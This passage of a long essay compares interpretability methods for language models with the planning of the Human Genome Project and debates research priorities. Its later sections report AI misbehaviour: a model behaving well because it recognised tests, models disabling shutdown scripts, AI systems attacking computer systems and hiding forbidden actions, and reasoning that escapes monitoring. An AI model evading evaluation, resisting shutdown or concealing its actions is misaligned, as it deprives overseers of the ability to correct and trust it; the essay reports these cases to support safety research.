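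Researchers have also repaired some faults. In one, called absorption, a specific entry displaces a general one. For example, an entry for "lion" may stop the entry for words beginning with L from activating on that word. Smith and colleagues credited Matryoshka autoencoders, which make a fairly small change to the loss, with substantial progress on absorption and on unwanted combinations.

The method is still widely used in 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an October survey, cites recent work that uses it to filter training data and search documents. Doubts also persist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that an autoencoder can function well without producing reproducible features. Arora and colleagues,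 among others, have gone back to analyzing neurons, and some groups are developing different decomposition methods.

### A known unit and a disputed one

In 1988 biologists knew what they had to read, and two careful laboratories would report the same nucleotide at each position. The only obstacles were cost and speed, so cheaper, faster sequencing was enough. With $3 billion and enough time, biologists could have sequenced most of the genome using the methods of 1987.

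Unlimited computing would not do the same for a language model today. Researchers could train larger dictionaries, but they would still have to decide which size to use, which of several runs to trust, and whether to use a dictionary at all when neurons might work as well. The training loss cannot settle these questions because, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged, it is only a proxy for interpretability. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, their standard measurements improved but the dictionary entries became harder to interpret, and they did not know why.

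Biologists in 1988 also disagreed about units, and they did not know how many genes there were. But a laboratory could sequence a stretch of DNA correctly without knowing where its genes began and ended, and other people could look for the genes later. The nearest equivalent of the DNA sequence in a neural network is the list of parameters, which researchers already have. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at the later step, finding the meaningful parts, so researchers who use them cannot leave the choice of unit to others.

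## Newer ways to break a network into parts

Researchers have responded to the faults of sparse autoencoders in several ways. Anthropic moved from reconstructing activations to imitating the computation between them. A group at Goodfire split up the network's parameters instead of its activations. OpenAI trained networks with few enough connections for people to trace directly. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that ordinary neurons are good enough units for much of the work.

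Developing new ways to break a network into parts is interpretability's counterpart to the investment in sequencing technology that the National Research Council committee recommended in 1988. Some of the new methods pass the committee's test of a five- to tenfold improvement on one measure, but none does so on a measure that covers a whole network and that researchers who use rival methods accept.

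Each layer of a language model has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and most of these methods treat them differently. Attention moves information between tokens. It has several units called heads, each of which selects the earlier tokens it takes information from. The MLP contains the neurons and works on one token at a time. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

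### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows what a network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output. Each feature in the transcoder has a direction it reads, *e*, and a direction it writes, *d*:

strength = max(0, *e*·*x* + *c*)

predicted output = *b* + the sum of each feature's strength × *d*

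Here *x* is the MLP's input, and *b* and *c* are constants. Training lowers the sum of the squared prediction error and a sparsity penalty, much as it does for an autoencoder. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic introduced in 2025, a feature reads at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. A single cross-layer feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers.

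Once transcoders replace all the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated by multiplication. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2, and its write direction multiplied by the read direction of a "say Austin" feature gives 0.6. The first feature then adds 1.2 to the second, before negative values are set to zero. Researchers calculate all such effects for one prompt, keeping the attention patterns from the original run, and discard the weak ones. The remaining network of features and links is an attribution graph. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

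The largest model in that work was Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which Anthropic trained a transcoder with 30 million features. In a smaller research model, replacing every MLP with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on about half of the test prompts. The graphs for individual prompts correct for this by adding the transcoder's errors back in, but those errors remain unexplained. Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

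An attribution graph explains one prompt, but a complete characterization would have to cover all prompts. Better features alone would not provide that, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The 0.6 in the example is a virtual weight, a fixed connection between two features. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so even unrelated features have overlapping directions and nonzero virtual weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic suspected that these were interference, accidental connections that are useless or harmful. Someone with a perfect list of features would still have to separate the real connections from the accidental ones. Turner and colleagues have begun to study how to do this in a single-layer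 model.

Transcoders are also poorly suited to attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) needed three designs to replace all of GPT-2: one for the MLPs, one for the part of attention that selects tokens, and one for the part that carries information from them.

### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces. A network probably doesn't use all of its weights on every input, so it should be possible to find pieces such that only a few matter for any given input. The pieces have to add up to the original weights. A transcoder has no such constraint, so it can imitate an MLP's output by a different calculation.

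The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), gave each component a value for every parameter in the network, so storing one component took as much memory as storing the network. Its successor of the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, cut each weight matrix *W* into much smaller pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input lies along one direction, *v*, and writes that amount along another, *u*. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows, which allows for superposition. Researchers tested both methods on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and they also tested the second on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

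*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with a method called VPD. The model was very small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and VPD decomposed about 28 million of them. Each piece of one of its 768 × 3,072 matrices takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 28 million.

VPD trains a second network to give every piece an importance between 0 and 1 on every token. A piece with importance 0 should be unnecessary there, so anyone should be able to switch it off, leave it on, or set it anywhere in between. A piece with importance 0.7 can vary only between 0.7 and 1. The output should stay nearly the same whatever the settings. Nobody can check every combination, so training uses a sample of them. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

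| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging settings a search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random settings |
| Importance | Needing many pieces on a token |
| Frequency | Needing the same piece on many tokens |
| Remainder | Any part of the original matrices that the pieces leave out |

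Allowing every combination of pieces rules out some misleading ways of splitting a matrix. Suppose a matrix copies a pair of numbers. Piece A copies the first number and piece B the second. A third piece, C, copies anything that lies along the diagonal, and a remainder cancels C so that all the pieces still add up to the original matrix. On the input (1, 1), C alone returns (1, 1), so a method that only counted active pieces would select C instead of A and B. Sparse autoencoders have the same "blue square" problem. But VPD also requires the output to stay correct when A and B are switched back on. Here the output would be (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), twice what it should be, so training rejects this use of C.

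The frequency term discourages the opposite fault, in which one piece does several unrelated jobs. For a piece that is fully important on *n* tokens, the term is proportional to *n* × log₂(1 + *n*). That product is 666 for one piece important on 100 tokens and 567 in total for two pieces important on 50 tokens each, so splitting the piece lowers the loss.

The main run had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 switched on for each token. The results depended heavily on which pieces were switched on. In the table, "compute recovered" is the share of the original training that the model needed to predict text equally well.

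| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together reproduce the model well, but the few pieces listed as important for each token do not. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces more than doubles the compute recovered, so some of them must be contributing. The decomposition also fails under a long enough search for damaging settings. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition has to survive every attack, but they say theirs is not robust at that level.

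The most encouraging result is that the number of pieces VPD uses barely changes when it is given more capacity. The researchers trained it with half, one, two and four times the main run's capacity, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, with about the same accuracy and sparsity. (The count is lower than 10,000 because they used a stricter definition of a live piece.) Transcoders trained on the same model kept using nearly all the extra capacity. With sparse autoencoders, researchers had no sign of when to stop adding pieces, so a count that levels off is progress, though it does not prove that the pieces are the right ones.

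VPD also works on attention. One head in the model's second layer put most of its attention on the previous token, and researchers usually treat such a head as a unit. Using VPD, the researchers found two pieces whose interaction directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same matrix made little difference. Anyone who studied only the one head would have missed part of the mechanism. In a separate test, the researchers edited the model's parameters by hand and changed how it predicts emotions.

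In May 2026 the group wrote in *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* that the approach was "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. By September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) had applied a form of VPD to Gemma 2 2B and to Qwen3 8B, which is about 120 times the size of the original test model. But in both models the pieces were more interpretable, if slightly less varied, without the losses that make them removable and make them add up to the parameters. The researchers left these losses out of their own new methods, partly because the losses damaged one method's results. They also doubted that the modular parts VPD aims for can be obtained at all. VPD may therefore be scaling to larger models by dropping the requirements that distinguished it from transcoders.

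### Networks built to be readable

In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI tried making the network itself simpler. They trained language models to predict the next token, as usual, but after each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then had few connections, which the researchers hoped would make the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

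They tested the models on simple Python tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the researchers could follow some of them from start to finish.

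A sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They also used the method to explain a specially trained model, not the models that people already use, although they had early results from linking the two kinds. The approach resembles sequencing a simpler organism to learn methods, as the committee recommended with yeast and the nematode worm.

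### Back to single neurons

The case for returning to neurons depends on what counts as one job. In the audits Cammarata used of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron, for example, responds to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

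Cammarata's most controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Retraining it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to much of the field. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network stored the feature this way. Re-examination showed that nothing later in the network used the combination. This weakens the original argument for superposition, but the evidence covers only one image model.

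Tigges and colleagues made the idea of a job more precise, using a different Qwen model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They then had AI agents describe each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, since a rough description is often enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

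Shone and Dunlap studied neurons by their outputs. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and they checked which words that list makes more likely. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely. This explains part of the disagreement with earlier research, which mostly judged neurons by the text that activated them. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

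Evidence from one model may not carry over to others. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They left out one group that is always on. inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous critic, calculated that including this group raised the share of active neurons their rule kept from 8 per cent to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the router's sorting of tokens explained much of why the neurons looked selective.

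If the neuron researchers are right, the MLPs need no learned dictionary, which would remove the main use of transcoders. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition should occur in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons, where it would create too much noise. On this view, autoencoders trained on the residual stream may still be useful. Linsefors, who worked on VPD, also points out that it finds fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. The test model had 12,288 neurons, while VPD found only about 10,000 live pieces in the entire network, including attention. A list of neurons also doesn't show how computation is divided among the attention heads, which is where parameter decomposition has its clearest advantage.

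### How the measures mislead

The most common measure is replacement error, the rise in prediction loss when a decomposition replaces the original network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained, like Gao and colleagues, that the usual way of reporting this makes poor decompositions look better than they are. In VPD's own results, the loss is 2.99 when each piece is scaled by its importance. A model guessing at random among its 50,277 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so compared with random guessing the pieces recover 97 per cent of the performance, but they recover only 9 per cent of the compute. Compute recovered gives a truer picture, but, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied, it is hard to work out for most models. It also depends on how efficiently the original model was trained.

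Methods also tend to do best on whatever they were trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with both kinds of transcoder by replacing all four MLPs of their small model. VPD did better at every level of sparsity, but the test measured how well each method preserved the model's final output. VPD had been trained to do that, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer. When the researchers trained the methods on the same objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, though it still did better than the transcoders on objectives it had not been trained for.

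A different problem with counting active parts is that they vary in size. In that four-layer model, a per-layer transcoder feature has one read and one write direction, or 1,536 numbers. A cross-layer feature from the first layer has one read and four write directions, or 3,840 numbers, the same as one VPD piece in an MLP. Five per-layer features therefore contain only as many numbers as two of these larger parts. Percentages can also mislead. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on a token fell from 38 to 22 per cent, but the number needed rose.

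Agreement between runs shows whether a method gives the same answer twice, but not whether the answer is right. Neurons score perfectly because finding them requires no training, and any fixed list of directions would too, even a random one. The measure is most useful for rejecting methods, such as autoencoders whose entries change from run to run.

Researchers test whether a part affects behaviour by switching it off or turning it up and seeing whether the output changes as expected. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) builds features from groups of neurons that are active together. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the output better than autoencoder entries, and better than the difference between average activations on two sets of labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap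 found that single neurons steer about as well as trained methods. But pushing activations in some direction can change what a model writes even if the model never uses that direction itself. Switching parts off can also mislead. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, and both look unused. Bushnaq's group found that searching for damaging combinations of parts to switch off made a real difference to which parts they identified as necessary, and thought this cast doubt on circuits found with weaker tests.

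Toy models avoid these difficulties because their builders know the right answer, and they are good at exposing specific faults. In one design, 64 small circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, in eight groups of eight, and only one circuit is active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues worked out that the importance term alone would not push VPD to split the eight groups into 64 circuits, which was one reason for adding the frequency term. But a toy model contains the kind of parts its builder chose, so a method that recovers them may still fail on a language model whose calculations are organised differently.

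### Has any method passed the committee's test?

Parameter decomposition has been scaled up a great deal. The small model of April 2026 had four layers and the same width as GPT-2 Small, so going from one GPT-2 layer to that whole model was roughly a fourfold increase. The step to an 8-billion-parameter model was far larger, but it counts as a hundredfold improvement only if the larger runs met the same standard. The doubts about VPD's central losses make it hard to accept that they did.

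The best available comparison for accuracy is with OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, which recovered about 10 per cent of the training compute. VPD recovers 8 to 27 per cent, depending on the settings, which is at most a 2.7-fold gain. The ratio understates VPD's result, because VPD replaced nearly all of its model and the autoencoder replaced only one layer. But GPT-4 is so much larger that the two figures are barely comparable. OpenAI's sparse models do pass on circuit size, with a 16-fold improvement, but fail badly on cost.

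Neurons come closest to passing because listing them takes no computing, whereas finding a full set of autoencoder features might take more than training the model did. Arora and colleagues needed no more neurons than autoencoder features to explain behaviour. Autoencoder researchers use the same measure, so they cannot easily dismiss the result. Using neurons to explain what MLPs do on particular prompts reduces the computing needed to find the parts by far more than tenfold. This saving does not extend to attention, and someone still has to describe the neurons and work out how they interact. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

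Sequencing laboratories could recognise a fivefold improvement because every machine produced the same thing. A correct nucleotide was worth the same whether it came from a capillary machine or a slab gel, so laboratories could settle most arguments by comparing the price per finished nucleotide. Transcoder features, VPD pieces and neurons are different things, and researchers have no agreed way to compare their value.

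## Should interpretability researchers wait for better methods?

Almost no one in the published debate wants interpretability researchers to stop work until better methods arrive, but there is disagreement about what to do in the meantime. Some want to fix decomposition first. Others want to keep working towards a complete characterization, starting with small networks. A third group wants to set both aims aside and use whatever methods help with current safety problems. The 1988 plan funded rough equivalents of all three at once: new sequencing technology, the genomes of simple organisms, and maps that gene hunters could use immediately. Interpretability has no committee to divide its funding this way, so research groups argue about which should come first.

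### Fixing decomposition first

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), published in January 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, made the case for work on methods. It described decomposition, or splitting a network into parts, as the first step in reverse engineering the network and as a central unsolved problem. It argued that researchers have to split a network before they can work out what each part does, so a bad split undermines all the later work. If a dictionary has an entry for "blue square" where the network has separate parts for colour and shape, even a perfect description of that entry will misdescribe the network.

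An older post, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, comes closest to the reasoning behind the 1988 plan. Its author thought that researchers almost never understood what a network was doing, and that this was a bigger obstacle than the effort their methods required. The post therefore recommended that they get very good at explaining small pieces and mostly ignore the effort of explaining whole models, since somebody could probably automate the steps in the long run, efficiently enough for even the largest models.

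The National Research Council committee also wanted to put off the expensive part, but it asked for pilot projects of a million nucleotides because it expected some problems to appear only in large jobs. Interpretability has had at least one such problem. Dictionaries from two runs on the same data agreed less as they got larger, so a study of small dictionaries alone would have made the method look more reliable than it is.

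Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a different objection, based on its own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall that after six months they had learned little about whether autoencoders could give an interpretable account of any activation. Lower reconstruction error was better, but nobody knew how low it had to be. The team learned far more from practical tests such as the one on harmful requests.

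Three people on the team, Nanda, Conmy and Chughtai, had also co-written *Open Problems*. They still call better methods a high priority, but they want people developing them to start from a task on which the standard methods have already failed. This is a sensible amendment because it gives researchers with rival methods a common test, though only for one task at a time.

### The case for full understanding

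Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of GPT-4, still wants to understand networks completely. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares current methods to debugging a program by printing values here and there. Each attempt gives a few clues, which may be misleading. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing as it runs, and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects complete understanding to bring a similar gain when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may only be pretending to share its developers' aims.

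Gao also argues that understanding stays useful as AI systems change. Future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

As evidence of progress, Gao points to a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour that involved more than 1,500 channels, spread across over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. OpenAI's sparse models use about six channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. Much of this 250-fold reduction comes from using a network that researchers trained to be simple. The 16-fold difference between the circuits of sparse and ordinary models is probably a fairer measure of what sparse training achieved. Gao would next like to produce a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's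 first and smallest GPT model, and use what is learned to attempt GPT-2.

The usual objection is that no human could understand the result. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that people probably cannot explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough to understand it. Printed as densely as the committee's million-page genome, a terabyte of text would fill more than 300 million pages.

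Length alone is a weak objection, since nobody reads the genome from end to end either. Biologists look things up in it, as the committee expected. A commenter on Gao's post makes a better argument. Even someone who answers only one question about a model at a time, with unlimited time to look up the relevant parts, cannot be certain of an answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. That requires an account of the whole model. Good approximate arguments might be enough, but the commenter has become less hopeful about them because when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may take over its work, making the part look unimportant.

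How much this matters depends on the question. The geneticists who found the cystic fibrosis gene had to identify one fault, and did not need to know what the rest of the genome did. Similarly, researchers can show that a model has a particular flaw even if their description of the model is very incomplete. Gao's aim is much harder to replace when they want to show that a model has no dangerous flaws, because they then have to rule out flaws in the rest of the model too.

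Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify the risk. The argument that Gao's measures of progress are good enough is less convincing. Researchers use weaker tests because every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones they can devise. Scores of zero leave plenty of room for improvement, but nobody can calculate a rate of progress from them.

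### Working on current safety problems

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, find a measurable proxy task for each, and try the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

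Their main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model misbehaved in none of them, but it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

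Nanda and colleagues note that if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they don't think this happened. They were struck that sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would find cleaner directions, did no better than steering, the simple technique used here. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to measurable tasks.

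In another investigation, the DeepMind team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour without looking inside the model. While solving a series of maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the instructions said that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the same fix.

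One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries rarely start from a plan for using them. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it. But it thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, and asks them to check after a few weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere.

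Lindsey's group is an awkward example for the task-first approach because the group does not really follow it. According to Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind, the team of five explores a question by trying many methods, and Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking the final result but not much help along the way. Nanda and colleagues say that this works for an unusually skilled group and advise most researchers to keep tighter limits. They may be right, but their best example then supports simple methods more than it supports choosing the task first.

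*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measured tasks will crowd out understanding. Researchers who study a network's internals have extra work to do, but they are judged by the same score as people who look only at its outputs. The projects that score best survive, whether or not anybody understands the model better. The 1988 committee saw a similar danger and paid for technology separately from gene hunting, so that researchers developing a new cloning method did not have to find a disease gene to keep their funding.

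Another commenter on Gao's post expects pragmatic tools to become less useful as people rely on them. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour, they may teach it to hide the behaviour from the detector. Full understanding might help them correct the cause instead. This objection applies mainly to developers who use a detector during training, because a model has much less opportunity to adapt to a detector used only to check it once it is finished.

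Events over the past year have strengthened one part of the pragmatic case and weakened another. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned to research that might help with safety within 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company needed to find out why. Answering that question often depends on learning what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so investigators need tools that work now.

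But Lindsey also reported that reading a model's written reasoning, one of DeepMind's favourite simple methods, may be getting less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read the written reasoning will miss more of it. That would make methods that inspect activations, and basic research on those methods, more valuable.

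There is still some interest in basic work at the companies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise to test whether incomplete tools could find a flaw in a model. A red team of researchers gave a language model a hidden objective by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). Several blue teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

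More than one blue team found the problem. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Nanda and colleagues also list extracting a hidden goal among the cases where sparse autoencoders helped people discover something unexpected.

That does not show how much the tools added. The investigators had a dataset that included some of the documents used for fine-tuning, which were a small fraction of the total but obviously suspicious to anyone who read them. Nanda and colleagues therefore describe some of the solutions as an elaborate way to search text by meaning. An autoencoder can help an investigator search by finding documents that activate an odd entry, but ordinary search software might find the same documents. The DeepMind researchers admired the exercise but thought it very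 unclear whether the approach would work on a real case, where nobody has planted the flaw and there may be no telltale documents.

A controlled version could measure what the tools add. Six teams would investigate the same model, and three of them, chosen at random, would have access to its internals. If access made no difference and only three teams succeeded, the chance that they would be the three with access is one in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. With ten teams, five of them with access, the chance of an equally clear split is one in 252. The organisers should also include models without a planted flaw, to see how often teams report a problem that isn't there.

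Even then, developers would need to know how the success rate on planted flaws carries over to real ones. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and a team finds 80 per cent of such flaws with no false alarms. If the team finds nothing in a model, the chance that it has a flaw drops from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones and the team catches only 40 per cent of them, the chance drops only to about 6 per cent. Finding nothing with a partial tool therefore makes a dangerous flaw less likely, but tests on planted flaws may overstate how much less.

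The geneticists who searched for the cystic fibrosis gene had an advantage because they could check a candidate gene by comparing it in patients and healthy people. In the Anthropic exercise, the red team could confirm the answer. Investigators of an ordinary model have no known answer to check against, so they must test their explanation another way, such as by using it to predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

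### Gemma Scope 2 as a shared resource

Few laboratories can afford to train sparse autoencoders for every layer of a large model, just as few laboratories in 1988 could clone and order a whole chromosome. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the ready-made autoencoders and transcoders that Google DeepMind offers for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, in all sizes up to 27 billion parameters. The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, which cover more than one layer at a time.

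Every autoencoder for a basic Gemma 3 model, which only continues text, has a second version adapted to the corresponding chat model. The chat versions matter because many safety problems appear only in conversation. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation suggests using the autoencoders to study jailbreaks and hallucinations. Anyone can download these tools, or explore them on a public website without running a model.

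Like a public clone collection, the suite saves each user from repeating the same preparatory work. But a clone is a piece of the genome itself, while a dictionary is one interpretation of a network, and training the dictionary again would give a partly different one. The Gemma 3 model, whose parameters Google also publishes, is a better counterpart to the clones. Researchers who distrust the dictionaries can study the model directly, which they cannot do with closed models. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could only speculate about why some Codex models resisted shutdown, because OpenAI does not publish those models.

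The suite will also go out of date faster than a clone collection. The first Gemma Scope covered the Gemma 2 models, and Google had to train new dictionaries for Gemma 3. Old suites keep some value because researchers can keep using an old model as a standard test subject, as biologists use the nematode worm. One group was still testing parameter decomposition on a Gemma 2 model in September 2026. But a result about Gemma 2 may not hold for the models that people now use.

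Mapping laboratories faced a similar problem when they replaced their yeast clones, but their sequence-tagged sites remained usable because the sites did not depend on any particular clone. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a fixed set of prompts or planted flaws with known answers, which researchers can use with any model and any decomposition method. Such a set would probably remain useful for longer than the dictionaries. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after giving lower priority to basic research on autoencoders, so it evidently thought a flawed tool was worth sharing.

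### Deadlines and automated researchers

Researchers who wait for better methods may get them too late. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that interpretability would probably become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to use such systems without knowing how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

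Amodei proposed gaining time by limiting exports of advanced chips to China. That might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even two full years would not be enough by Amodei's own dates. If powerful systems came at the end of 2027 and interpretability matured in April 2030, the gap would be 28 months, and on the less favourable dates it is about nine years. But Amodei expects each advance in interpretability to help somewhat, even if the field does not mature in time. The essay is therefore a better argument for improving partial tools than for attempting a complete characterization before powerful systems arrive.

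Later forecasts have not moved the deadline back. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They count AI researchers as superhuman, roughly, if a company would rather have them and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before this update, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

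The same forecast is also a reason to wait. If AI systems can soon do most of the research, a person who spends a year labelling the parts of a network today may be doing work that a machine could later do in days. AI is already speeding up research. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that AI speeds up the work about 1.7 times, enough to cut a year's work to seven months.

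Interpretability researchers already use AI for some of their routine work. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, explains that the company has language models describe what each part of a network represents. These descriptions get better as language models do, without any effort from interpretability researchers, so this step is the best candidate for postponement.

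Other steps are less suitable. Researchers cannot automate a procedure for explaining networks until they have found one that works or trust an AI system to find one. Cheap labour also does not directly lower the cost of computing, which was the main obstacle to a full dictionary in 2024, although an AI researcher might invent a more efficient method. The systems that would do the analysis are also the ones people most want to check. If a model might conceal its aims, its developers should not rely on its account of a similar model unless they can verify that account by other means, so at least some checking methods have to exist before the automated researchers do.

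### Calculating when to start

In the Sequoia Capital interview, the investor Roelof Botha compared Goodfire's work to the Human Genome Project: biologists learned to read DNA and can now edit it, and Goodfire hopes to do the same with networks. Ho replied that the company thought about the analogy a lot, but neither discussed the order of the work or when the expensive part should begin. Ho predicted that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028, but added that this might require a deeper understanding of a network's units of computation.

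To calculate the best time to start on a network, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as one unit of finished work, then measure how fast its cost is falling. They would also need to know how fast the total work grows as companies replace their models, which the 1988 committee could ignore for the genome.

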